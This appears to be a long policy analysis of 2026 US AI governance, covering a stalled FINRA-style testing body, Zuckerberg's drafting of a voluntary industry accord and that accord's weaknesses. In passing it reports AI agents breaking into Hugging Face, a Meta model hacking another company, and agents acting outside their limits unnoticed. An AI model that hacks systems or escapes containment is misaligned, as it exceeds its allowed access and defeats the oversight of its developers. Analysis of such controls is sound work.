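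Politico's account relied on two anonymous sources. A senior White House official with direct knowledge of the conversation said that Zuckerberg told Trump he opposed the plan. A second person, whom Politico described only as familiar with the matter, said that Trump had called Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change his position. According to this person, Zuckerberg said that anyone the White House appointed to the body should share Trump's approach to AI, which most people regard as light-touch.

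In the second version, which is kinder to Zuckerberg, he was answering a question from the president rather than lobbying him. This does not contradict the first version, because he could have told Trump he disliked the plan and added that the right people should run the body if it went ahead. A later Wall Street Journal report, carried by the Hindustan Times, gave some support to both versions. Its sources said that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk were concerned about who would be chosen for the body, and that they told Trump they preferred his current light-touch approach. Zuckerberg most likely made his opposition clear and also raised the question of appointments. Whether he asked Trump outright to drop the plan remains unknown.

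Zuckerberg's reported condition about appointments could have weakened the body considerably even if Trump had gone ahead with it. Thomas wanted the board to be independent of the White House because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. In his design, only the board could remove its members, and the supervising agency could veto candidates but not choose them. If the White House picked people for their agreement with the president, the body would lose much of that independence and might be run by people who saw little need for testing.

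### Who would have controlled the body?

Many industry executives supported the FINRA-style plan. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk did not, partly because, according to the Journal's sources, they thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is a version of the concern about regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of their regulator or some of them use it against their rivals. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) had already described Huang and Zuckerberg as fearing a small group of gatekeepers, and Amodei and his allies as fearing that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them.

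There were good reasons for the worry. Under Hassabis's plan, the leading labs would advise on the first tests, and the thresholds would determine which companies had to take them. The body's staff would need experience found mostly inside those labs. Thomas, who supported the model, acknowledged that established companies would want membership boundaries that favored them. He also thought that companies deploying open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) should follow the supervising agency's rules without taking part in the body. Zuckerberg had particular reason to fear that version because Meta had just released a new open-weight model. Hassabis, by contrast, wanted open-source developers represented on the board.

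Supporters had a partial answer in the exemption for smaller developers. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argued that the exemption avoided the charge of regulatory capture, because established companies could not use the rules to hold back start-ups. But the exemption does not help a company such as Meta or xAI, which is large enough to come under the rules and still has stronger rivals.

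The design of the board is a better answer. If the AI body copied FINRA's proportions, the public governors would outnumber all the industry's governors, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could not outvote them. Thomas wanted developers to elect the industry's governors, so that no company would own a seat, and wanted each new independent governor to win majorities among both the industry governors and the independent ones. A government agency could also overrule the body if it favoured some of its members, as the SEC can with FINRA. Capture would still be possible, and Nguyen and colleagues noted concerns that even a board with a public majority can drift as its members' interests change. But the objection applies more to a badly designed body than to the idea in general, and in August the White House had not settled the design.

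Sacks made the argument most combatively in a post on 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without asking anyone. In his view, they wanted a cartel, with an approval process to replace product-liability law. He also disputed the independence of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saying that it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He objected to having such evaluators police companies that were not at the frontier.

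He was right that one company can pause on its own, but it may lose its place to a competitor. An earlier Lawfare article on AI regulation called the risk a collective action problem for this reason. Two dominant companies that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law, so Thomas included an antitrust exception in his proposal. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop asking for one, yet in the same post he told them that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". His claim that only the leaders need watching is also hard to reconcile with the Meta model's hack of another company in August.

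His point about evaluators is more useful. If the people who test models have close ties to one developer, the other developers have a fair complaint. The objectors could have asked for FINRA's ban on material business relationships, which would be an obvious rule to borrow.

The objectors were probably protecting their own interests to a large extent. The voluntary framework that agencies finished in August left out open models, but Hassabis's proposed body could have covered them, so Meta might have lost an exemption. MyJoyOnline quoted Zuckerberg's complaint that American open models already faced too much "friction". Platformer, a technology newsletter, went through the other requests in his essay and found that one after another would benefit Meta, from faster approval of data centres to legal protection for training models on the output of other companies' systems. Huang sells chips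 to companies that would need fewer of them in a coordinated slowdown.

Musk welcomed Hassabis's framework in July, as almost every prominent executive did, but about a month later he was arguing against the White House's plan. The public reports do not explain why. He may have accepted the principle but disliked the likely appointees, or he may have changed his mind.

The supporters had their own interests. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted relief from sudden government interventions that had hurt them badly in June, and Google's scientist was promoting a structure that Google had already endorsed. But the three companies were not all pushing for the same scheme. Amodei had asked for a government agency with power to block his own company's models. That makes an attempt at regulatory capture seem less likely, though a strict regime could still hurt weaker rivals more than Anthropic.

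The objectors were self-interested, but they identified a real weakness in an unfinished plan. According to the reports, they asked Trump to keep things as they were, and Zuckerberg wanted any appointees to share Trump's outlook. Neither would have made the testing of AI models more impartial, and that counts against them. They could instead have pressed for a public majority on the board, strict conflict-of-interest rules or a seat for open-source developers.

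### How the plan stalled

The plan initially survived Zuckerberg's call. Mint's report, based on Politico's article of 3 September, still described it as under active review, and Constantin listed it the next day as one of two options. By mid-September the Journal was reporting that the three executives had "successfully stalled the plan" and that Trump had not agreed to set up the body, which frustrated some of his staff. The Journal called it another potential order that industry executives had worked to scuttle, after the one in May. There was no public announcement that the plan had ended.

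Zuckerberg's call seems to deserve only part of the credit. He, Huang and Musk spoke to Trump separately over several weeks, and the reports do not say in what order or whom Trump found most convincing. They made similar arguments, so each conversation would have reinforced the others. Sacks was also publicly attacking the plan in the same period and had a rival scheme. Trump had declined to sign a much milder measure in May and was still rejecting calls for regulation in mid-September, so he might well have turned down a new regulator without hearing from Zuckerberg.

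There are two reasons to think the call mattered somewhat. It came within days of the officials' presentation, probably before Trump had made up his mind, and Trump placed it himself, which suggests that he wanted Zuckerberg's opinion. Zuckerberg could also tell him that a large AI developer opposed the plan, while the plan's supporters were saying the industry wanted it. Musk could say the same, but Huang could not quite, since Nvidia is mainly a supplier to those developers. The evidence therefore supports saying that Zuckerberg was one of three executives who helped to stop the plan, but not that his call stopped it.

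The idea of compulsory review survived in Congress. Before the November elections, the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe. Companies could appeal to a federal court. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article that cites Reuters for the bill, also reports that Sacks now expected Democrats to push for a federal department that would have to approve every frontier model. Such a department would be considerably stricter than the industry-run body he had helped to defeat.

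## The state dinner, the draft and the White House lunch

Johnson had been publicly asking for a meeting between Trump and the heads of the AI companies for at least eleven days before he sat next to Zuckerberg at the state dinner. The meeting took place on 29 September. If the reports are right, Zuckerberg's contribution was a text for the executives to sign there.

### Johnson's call for a meeting

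On Saturday 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Musk publicly agreed. House Democrats were pressing Johnson to cancel the recess and pass a law on AI safeguards, and he responded in two television interviews the next day. In *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, Phifer (2026) reported that Johnson opposed "some sort of emergency moratorium" by Congress and would recall the House for a vote only "if we had a solution".

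Johnson doubted that there was one, because the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be. "There's no consensus among them," he said, adding that Congress knew less about the technology than they did. He wanted the executives to take responsibility for their products' safety. He also said on CNN that they needed to "come together in a meeting with us" and work out the right balance, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

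Johnson was right that the executives disagreed about rules. Amodei had asked for a federal agency and Hassabis for an industry-funded body, while Zuckerberg wanted neither. But they agreed more about the pace of development than Johnson allowed, since, as Phifer noted, the four biggest laboratories had just endorsed slowing down. Zuckerberg and Huang did not accept slowing down, so a meeting held to find something everyone could accept was always likely to leave it out.

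Within days Johnson was talking about the meeting as if it were settled. ABC News' *Trump, House Speaker Johnson expected to meet with tech CEOs on AI* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that there would be a deliberate discussion of the companies' responsibility for safety and "what role, if any, the government has to play in that". By 17 September the press was reporting the plans. *Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson will reportedly meet tech CEOs* (Stan, 2026) notes that the House had left Washington until after the midterm elections. No bill could pass before November, so the only quick results the meeting could produce were an order from Trump or a promise from the companies.

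The lunch was clearly already planned by the evening of the state dinner, 24 September, because Axios published the date of the meeting at 6:44 p.m. Washington time that day. In Semafor's account of the dinner conversation, as retold by NDTV, Zuckerberg and Huang went on to discuss what the companies could agree on before their next meeting with Trump, which means they already expected one.

### The dinner conversation

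The reports do not say whether Zuckerberg or Johnson brought up AI regulation at the table, or what either man wanted from the other.

They also differ slightly about where the idea of a pledge came from. Gold wrote that it came from the conversation, and that Zuckerberg started thinking about it during the dinner. In that version, Johnson may have prompted the idea or even suggested part of it. Business Insider, as the Vietnamese site 24h relayed it, reported that Zuckerberg brought the idea up with Johnson, which implies it was his from the start.

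Johnson's public statements make the first version easy to believe. He had been complaining since 13 September that the companies could not agree, and a short list of principles they could all sign was an obvious answer. Perhaps he repeated the complaint at the table and Zuckerberg offered to solve the problem. That is a guess, but it fits the known facts at least as well as the idea that Zuckerberg arrived with a plan and persuaded Johnson to support it. Johnson needed little persuading because he already wanted companies to take the lead on safety.

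Some of the other executives also attended. An Associated Press photograph published by 24h shows Altman talking with Zuckerberg that evening, though nothing suggests that they discussed a pledge. Financial Express' *Amodei, Zuckerberg, Pichai* noted that Amodei was absent. He was the executive who had argued most prominently for a slowdown, and the alternative to it began to take shape at the dinner.

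### Four days to write and circulate a draft

Zuckerberg next approached Huang, and they discussed a set of principles for the major AI companies. Zuckerberg sent a draft to the other executives before the lunch, but the reports do not give the day. He had at most from Thursday night until Tuesday midday, including a weekend, which is very little time for half a dozen companies and their lawyers to consider even 300 words.

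Huang gathered support for the draft. 24h names Pichai, Nadella, Amodei, Musk and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, among those whose backing he sought. As a supplier, he could approach the companies without being seen mainly as a rival developer, as Zuckerberg might have been.

Huang also had unusual access to the president. Trump used to call him at night to consult him on major policy decisions, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*. Late in 2025 Huang told a small group in the Oval Office that Trump needed to act against the growing patchwork of state AI laws, and shortly afterwards Trump signed an order targeting those laws. Executives deciding whether to sign a pledge could assume that Trump would probably be pleased with one that Huang backed.

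Two of Politico's sources said that administration officials and Huang helped to shape the text before the lunch, according to Stan. There were reportedly also contacts with Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick's department already tested AI models, so it had an interest in any promise about outside evaluation. It is unclear what the officials changed, or whether they mostly approved what they received. Business Insider reported that Johnson, Zuckerberg and Huang stayed in close contact after the dinner to finish the text.

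Trump had a private dinner with Amodei on Sunday 27 September. Beforehand he told reporters that they would talk about AI regulation, and summed up his view as "let's go and let's win". According to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Anthropic planned at that point to send one of its co-founders, Tom Brown, to the lunch, and Amodei was not expected to attend. By Monday, he was expected to go. It is unclear whether the dinner led to the change, because the White House released no details of it and nobody has reported whether the two men discussed the draft.

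Without Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of caution, the accord would have looked like a statement by one faction. Anthropic had its own reasons to cooperate. Trump had called its leaders "leftwing nut jobs", and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after it objected to the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A judge had upheld that designation earlier in September. A company in that position might well sign a short, fairly general text that the president wanted, even if it thought the text too weak.

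On Monday Johnson repeated his position on Fox Business. He said that the country did not need a moratorium, and that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress were to "jump in and hyper-regulate this". But KSL's *Trump's AI meeting with tech CEOs to focus on finding balance* reported that he also called for transparency and "some oversight", with a possible role for the Justice Department if things went wrong. He did not say who should provide the oversight. If he had been working on the pledge all weekend, as Business Insider's account implies, he probably had its internal and external reviews in mind.

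His original plan had also included the leaders of Congress. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, told reporters on Monday he would not attend, according to CBS News' *Trump, Johnson to meet with AI execs at White House*. He met Amodei separately at the Capitol that day. Thune's absence mattered because he was the leader who could bring a bill to the Senate floor.

### The lunch on 29 September

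Trump had rejected restrictions on AI before the lunch began, so anyone who still hoped for a regulator would have had to change his mind there. Earlier on Tuesday he launched a government chatbot, America.gov, and promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that he also ruled out supporting calls for guardrails or other restrictions.

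The lunch took place in the East Room. Huang sat to Trump's right and Musk to his left, and Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella* reported that Zuckerberg and Pichai sat close to the president. The three executives who had helped stall the FINRA-style body in August therefore all sat near Trump. Vance, Bessent and Johnson also attended, as did roughly two dozen chief executives, some from companies that do not build frontier models, such as the chipmaker Broadcom and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Brockman represented OpenAI in Altman's place.

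Zuckerberg presented the text to the group, according to 24h's account of a Politico report. This made him more visible than circulating a document would have, and it suggests that the others accepted him as the person responsible for the proposal and that he did not mind Trump seeing him in that role.

Amodei raised his concerns about AI during the lunch, and Zuckerberg replied that the best way to address them was to carry out the principles the industry had agreed, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited by the Greek site topontiki.gr in *«Ρήγμα» στην κορυφή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026). Zuckerberg cleverly presented the pledge as a response to Amodei's worries, which made further objections look like a lack of commitment to it. He did not address the argument that companies might be unable to control their models at the current pace, however well they carried out the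 principles. Huang and others also asked Amodei why he sounded so extreme in public, and he replied that it was important to be honest. According to Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, this happened just after the executives had agreed to sign. The questions therefore probably had no effect on the agreement.

Accounts of the mood vary. *Techmiljardärerna rök ihop om AI bakom Vita husets stängda dörrar*, from the Swedish site Dagens PS, described a bitter quarrel, which is stronger wording than in the other retellings of the same Journal report. It also quoted Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's choice as his next AI adviser, who called the meeting one of the most constructive and collegial industry gatherings he had ever seen. Clayton spoke on the record, but as a member of the administration he was unlikely to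 describe a row. The executives may have been polite while disagreeing about a good deal.

Afterwards they gathered around Trump outside the West Wing. Johnson told reporters that "we have just formally signed a new document" and that they would see it later that day. Trump posted it late that night, so for several hours journalists had to describe the accord mainly from what he, Johnson and the executives told them.

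### How Johnson and Zuckerberg presented the accord

Johnson called the lunch one of the most historic gatherings ever held in the building. In the remarks that Turton released for his office, he described the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, which he summarised as "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review". He said this was important because people needed to be "providing oversight and transparency", the same two things he had asked for on Monday. It was now clear that the companies would provide them, with help from outside reviewers, while the White House and Congress would "guide" the industry.

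He also returned to the industry's lack of consensus, and called building consensus at the lunch "a very, very important first step". He credited Trump with getting all the executives into one room.

Johnson's position had barely changed since 13 September. He had opposed a moratorium, wanted companies to take responsibility and doubted that Congress could write good rules. The accord let him say that something had been done, which made the lack of a vote easier to defend. He promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" and deliberate further, but Roll Call pointed out that he did not commit to legislation. He had earlier said that the House should be recalled only if there was a solution to vote on, and the accord did not meet that condition because a voluntary pledge needs no vote.

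Trump described it a little differently, telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Johnson had talked about controls within each company and reviews by outsiders, which would not require rivals to inspect one another. Trump also thought that the Justice Department and the FBI already supplied regulation "automatically". They can investigate crimes, but that is very different from checking a model before its release.

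Zuckerberg was more modest than either of them. He called the agreement a "good step forward" and told reporters that it was not meant to be the only thing the companies would ever do. He described it as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to".

The search for common ground suited Zuckerberg because he wanted less than Amodei did. If every major developer has to agree, the company that wants the least can hold out until the others reduce their demands to match. He also slightly overstated the agreement, since Microsoft and Amazon had people at the table and did not sign. Still, Amodei and Zuckerberg had signed the same document, which few people would have expected two weeks earlier.

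His phrase "a start" could have been a sincere offer to go further, or a convenient answer for reporters who thought the accord was thin. The second reading is more tempting because Zuckerberg had opposed the most developed plan for a next step only a month before, in his August call with Trump.

### The sources for Zuckerberg's role

Almost everything known about events between the dinner and the lunch comes from people who would not give their names.

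| Source | Basis | What it attributes to Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor (Gold) | One unnamed source, confirmed by two others | The idea came from his talk with Johnson, and he sent round a draft |
| Politico, through Stan | Five unnamed people familiar with the meeting | He was the chief architect; two of the five said Huang and officials helped shape the text |
| Business Insider, through 24h | Sources not given in the retelling | He raised the idea with Johnson and finished the text with him and Huang |
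| Wall Street Journal, through topontiki.gr | Unnamed sources | He answered Amodei by pointing to the principles |
| Zuckerberg himself | On the record | "We drafted" the principles |
| Meta | On the record | It declined to comment to Politico |

Semafor and Politico provide the best evidence, but they may have fewer than eight different sources between them. Politico confirmed the story within hours, and some of the same people may have talked to both. The news site Implicator based its version on these two reports and the Journal's reporting, so it adds no independent confirmation.

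The evidence for the draft is much stronger than the evidence for the dinner conversation that is supposed to have inspired it. Anyone who received the draft could say that it came from Zuckerberg, and a pledge sent to several companies leaves emails and many witnesses. Very few people could have heard what he and Johnson said to each other at dinner. Politico described its five sources as familiar with the meeting, which probably means the lunch, so some of them may have known about the dinner only from what Zuckerberg or Johnson told them later.

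Zuckerberg's allies and the accord's critics both had reasons to make his part sound large. His allies could present him as the man who united a divided industry and pleased the president, while critics could suggest that a company had written its own rules. Officials had a reason to emphasise their own contribution, and two of Politico's sources did mention one. These motives are a reason to be careful about words such as "chief", though they don't make the central claim doubtful.

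Meta declined to comment, which is weak evidence for the reports. It could have disputed them, as it did in May over the timing of Zuckerberg's call about Trump's executive order. But a company may have other reasons to stay quiet about a flattering report, especially if it would prefer others to share the credit. Nvidia and the White House had not responded when 24h published its article.

Zuckerberg's words are the only direct evidence on the record. "We drafted" confirms that he took part in the writing, but "we" could mean Meta, Zuckerberg and Huang, or all the companies that signed. He was standing among other executives who had just agreed to the text, so it would have been natural to include them.

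### Pitched, shaped, drafted or chief architect?

Journalists used four different expressions for what Zuckerberg did, and they do not all claim the same thing.

According to an online summary of Stan's article, Zuckerberg "pitched" the accord at the state dinner. The word is doubtful for the dinner itself, though fair for the days after it. To pitch the accord at the dinner, he would have needed a fairly definite proposal by then and would have had to put it to Johnson, and only Business Insider's version clearly supports that. If he only started thinking about a pledge during the dinner, as Gold reported, he pitched it later, first to Huang and then to the other executives. Presenting the text at the lunch would also count as a pitch.

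"Shaped", the word in Gold's headline, is the weakest claim. A person can shape a pledge by proposing it or by changing a few important lines, and several people can shape the same one. All the accounts support that claim, and Politico's sources described what Huang and the officials did in similar terms.

"Drafted" is more specific. Good evidence, including his own remark, indicates that the first text the executives received came from Zuckerberg. He may not have written it himself, since chief executives often leave such work to their staff, though the reports do not name anyone else at Meta who worked on it. People outside the group also cannot tell how much of his draft survived in the version Trump posted, because the draft does not seem to have become public. It is therefore safer to say that Zuckerberg produced the first draft than that he wrote the accord.

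The first draft gave Zuckerberg considerable influence even if others changed it. Amodei's September essay had called for a slower pace and for permanent evaluators inside the companies, in partnership with the government. Zuckerberg could leave both out without having to argue against them, and an executive who wanted either one had to ask for an addition to his draft, with a few days left and a lunch with the president already arranged.

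Politico's "chief architect" gives Zuckerberg the most credit, because it ranks him above everyone else involved, though it allows for other contributors. The five people apparently agreed on it, including the two who mentioned Huang and the officials, and it fits the reports that Zuckerberg proposed the principles, circulated them and presented them at the lunch. Huang has the best claim to second place, since without his support the draft might have remained one company's suggestion. Apart from Business Insider's account, no report gives Johnson a part in writing the principles, but he had called for the meeting and for a consensus before Zuckerberg offered one. The evidence supports "architect" reasonably well if it means the person mainly responsible for the proposal, but it does not support the broader idea that Zuckerberg created the demand for an agreement.

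## What the accord says and who signed it

The accord fits on one page and consists mostly of four promises about controls inside each company. The signers also agreed to meet regularly about standards and added a sentence about possible future laws. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes nearly all of the text that Trump posted on Truth Social. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out that the new term "super intelligence" appears only in the accord's title.

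### The preamble

The accord begins by stating that each company must make its own technology safe and earn the public's trust. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should therefore have internal controls to ensure the technology "behaves as intended". This leaves responsibility with the individual company, which is close to Zuckerberg's view that each laboratory should set its own pace.

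The phrase "as intended" appears twice more in the promises that follow, and it narrows what the accord covers. It fits the case of a model that escapes its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July, better than it fits the worry about Mythos, because a model that helps a criminal break into a bank may be doing just what its user asked.

It is also unclear how many companies the signers had in mind. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that few companies train AI models but far more deploy them. If "training and deploying" means doing both, a business that only runs another developer's model falls outside the preamble. In any case, only six companies made a commitment, saying they would carry out the steps whether or not anyone required it.

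### The four promises

Each company promised "robust internal controls" that track its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers gave it) in training and in use. The companies named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of areas to watch. They also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that this matters because developers now connect frontier models to software tools and computer environments, where a model can do much more than produce text or images.

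The promise about hacking is the firmest in the document because it requires a company to ensure a result. For biological and chemical threats, a company only has to monitor. The signers did not set a level of model ability at which it must act or say what it should do then, so a company that found its model could help make a nerve agent would have kept this promise without doing anything further.

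Each company promised to "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes "any issues". The company decides whether a dangerous ability counts as an issue. The text doesn't specify whether the team must be separate from the people who run the controls, which executive it answers to, or what it can do if that executive disagrees. The wording would allow a team that can only write memos, which would be a much weaker safeguard than a team that can delay a release.

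The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Auditors usually check whether a company follows its procedures, while evaluators usually test the model itself, for instance by trying to get it to do something dangerous. Under the accord, either would assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Since each company decides what it intends, one with modest controls that work could get a better report than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. Business Standard notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method.

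The accord does not specify who chooses or pays the auditor. CNA reported that the White House later said the companies would "hire" their auditors by the end of December, so each company will apparently choose and pay its own. Listed companies also pay their financial auditors, but the board's audit committee must choose them, they follow standards that the company did not write, and investors can read their opinions. The accord has none of these protections. It also does not specify how much access the auditor gets or how often it returns. States may fill some of these gaps. New California laws create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring.

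Finally, each company promised to designate an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes any problems they find. The text gives nobody outside the company, including the government and the other five signers, a right to see those reports. Crowell & Moring compares the committee to a 2025 recommendation by an SEC advisory committee that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, but the accord does not call for this disclosure.

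An independent director normally has no job at the company and no important business with it. Such directors may still find it hard to resist a founder who can vote them out. Zuckerberg can do this at Meta because he controls most of the votes. For xAI, the committee will presumably be part of SpaceX's board.

The text contains no penalties or timeline, as Stan noted two days after the signing. It also does not explicitly give anyone the power to stop a release. This is probably the most serious gap, because a company may well discover a problem shortly before it wants to launch a model, when delay is expensive and a rival may be about to launch its own. The board committee could presumably order a delay under its general duty to get problems fixed, but it could also accept a promise to fix them after the launch.

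### Meetings on standards, and later laws

The regular meetings, meant to "establish standards and best practices", are the only thing the companies agreed to do together. They matter because common standards could give words such as "robust" and "independent" a definite meaning, and an auditor could then measure a company against something other than its own intentions. But the text does not set a date for the first standards or cover what happens if the six disagree, and it gives neither the government nor outside experts a place at the meetings.

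Crowell & Moring warns that meetings between competitors may also raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among AI companies to "pace" development. Agreeing on how to detect a rogue model is probably easier to defend than agreeing to slow down, because it doesn't have to keep any product off the market. Still, the accord cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law, and lawyers worried about antitrust claims could easily keep the standards vague.

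The signers were tentative about legislation, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read this as leaving open a tougher federal regime. The wording only partly supports that reading, because "these steps" are the four promises. A law that copied them could add deadlines and fines, which would be a real improvement, but it would not by itself let the government test a model or keep one off the market.

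According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, already proposed in Congress, includes many of the accord's principles, among them internal risk management and third-party evaluation. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said in the week of the signing that Congress would eventually need to legislate on AI safety, Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reported.

### Who signed and who did not

Amodei signed for Anthropic, Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI. Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed in place of its chief executive. Trump also signed, although none of the promises requires the government to do anything.

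Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir. Apple did not attend.

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon seems to have given a public reason for its absence. Perhaps the organisers wanted only the leading developers of frontier models, but that would not explain why they included Nvidia, which mainly supplies chips. Microsoft's Satya Nadella does not appear to object to controls in principle. In the same week, according to Asianet Newsable, he stressed that company policy must be able to govern AI agents and their actions.

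The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters because many businesses use AI models through their cloud services. This makes them among the most important of the deployers that Crowell & Moring had in mind. A signatory's model may pass through all its developer's controls and still reach customers through a company that has not signed the accord.

### What the companies were already doing

AP reported that the companies had already promised some of these measures or were taking them in some form. Business Standard reported that many developers have internal safety teams, evaluate their own models, attack them to look for weaknesses and publish safety assessments.

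OpenAI, one of the signatories, had gone further than the accord by setting up controls that could stop a launch. In September 2024 it announced that a safety committee of its board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The day before the lunch, it cancelled Astra 6.1 after internal tests.

The accord may change little for such a company apart from the outside check on its controls, though it could change more at companies that had done less. The overlap also helps explain how six rivals agreed within days, since none had to accept much that was new or expensive.

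### Comparison with the FINRA-style body

The plan that stalled in August would have put one organisation in charge of testing every company's models. The White House never finalised its design, so the table is based mostly on Hassabis's essay.

| | The accord | FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards | None yet; the companies are to develop them | One set of benchmarks and thresholds for all frontier models |
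| Testing before release | Not required | Up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first and compulsory later |
| Independence | Each company has its own outside auditor and board committee | A separate organisation with independent experts on its board |
| Funding | Not stated; each company will apparently pay its own auditor | Mostly the industry as a whole |
| Government supervision | None | A federal agency, the SEC in the White House plan |
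| Sanctions | None | Exclusion from the US market in the compulsory stage |

The industry would pay in both cases, but a company unhappy with its own auditor can hire another one next year. It would have a harder time getting rid of a body that all its competitors also paid for, particularly one overseen by a government agency.

Developers can still have their models tested before release through the voluntary government review under the June order, but the accord does not require it.

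The accord has two advantages over the FINRA-style plan. The companies could start at once, whereas compulsory testing needed a law. Their controls are also supposed to operate from training onwards, so they can catch problems before anyone outside the company sees the model.

### An illustration: the break-in at Hugging Face

The following comparison is the author's own illustration. It describes the July break-in in general terms and sets out what each arrangement would have required if it had been in force at the time.

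Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during internal testing. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the lunch that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

Under the accord, OpenAI would have needed controls to ensure that its models did not hack anything in unintended ways. This promise fits the case almost exactly, probably because of when Zuckerberg drafted it. An internal team would have had to check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor would have assessed it too. The auditor might have noticed that the agents could get out, but the accord sets no schedule for audits, so the first one might not have happened until August.

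The board committee might have helped most. If the people who gave the warnings had been on the checking team, their reports would have gone to independent directors as well as executives, and the executives could not have dismissed them so quietly. But the accord has no channel for warnings from other employees, and the directors might have agreed with the executives.

A FINRA-style body might well have missed the danger. Its testers would have received a model up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI was using these models internally. If the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not yet submitted, the body would not have examined it. If they ran on one the body had already tested, its testers would have looked for hacking ability and attempts to get around safety restrictions, and might have found both. But they would not have tested the systems meant to contain the model, which also failed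 in July.

After the break-in, the accord would have required OpenAI to fix the problem and report it to its own directors, but not to tell Hugging Face, the government or the public. OpenAI did disclose the breach in July, but another company could keep a similar incident secret without breaking the accord. State laws may require more, since Crowell & Moring notes that several recent ones cover reporting of critical incidents.

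The FINRA-style body could have rewritten its tests for every developer at once. In the compulsory stage, it could have kept OpenAI's next model off the American market until the model passed. Hassabis also wanted it to be able to coordinate a slowdown. Those powers would have been useful beyond OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own, according to Common Dreams.

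The accord could have done more than the FINRA-style body to prevent this break-in, if OpenAI had carried it out well, but the FINRA-style body could have done more about it afterwards. A sensible system would probably combine the accord's controls during training and internal use with an outside body that can act on what they reveal.

### The dispute over enforceability

Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called the accord "entirely unenforceable" the day after the signing. He compared it to letting a fox guard a henhouse (Prior, 2026, *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's Hands-Off Approach To AI Safety*). Jeffries pointed to AI agents that had acted outside their limits without their developers noticing, and argued that Congress should pass binding rules in the current session.

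He is right that the accord has no penalties, though "entirely" may slightly overstate it. American law forbids companies to deceive their customers or investors, so a company that advertised an outside audit and never arranged one might get into legal trouble. It would be far harder to show that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls.

Trump answered that the accord is "morally binding". When a reporter asked why the rules should not be tougher, he said that the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal. A moral commitment can have some force, since these executives signed their names beside the president's and a company that wants to sell shares to the public has reason to care about its reputation. But that pressure works only if outsiders can tell who has kept the promise, and the companies did not agree to publish their auditors' findings.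 That is arguably a worse omission in a voluntary pledge than the lack of fines.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to relying so heavily on self-policing. He told AP that it was crucial that the leading laboratories' intentions match the interests of the American public, and that incidents such as the recent hacks would have greater consequences as models improved. This is a good criticism of the text, because "as intended" means as the company intended, and an audit against that standard cannot show whether the company intended the right thing. Zuckerberg used the same standard in defending the accord, telling reporters that it aimed to assure customers that the technology "works in the way that we intend".

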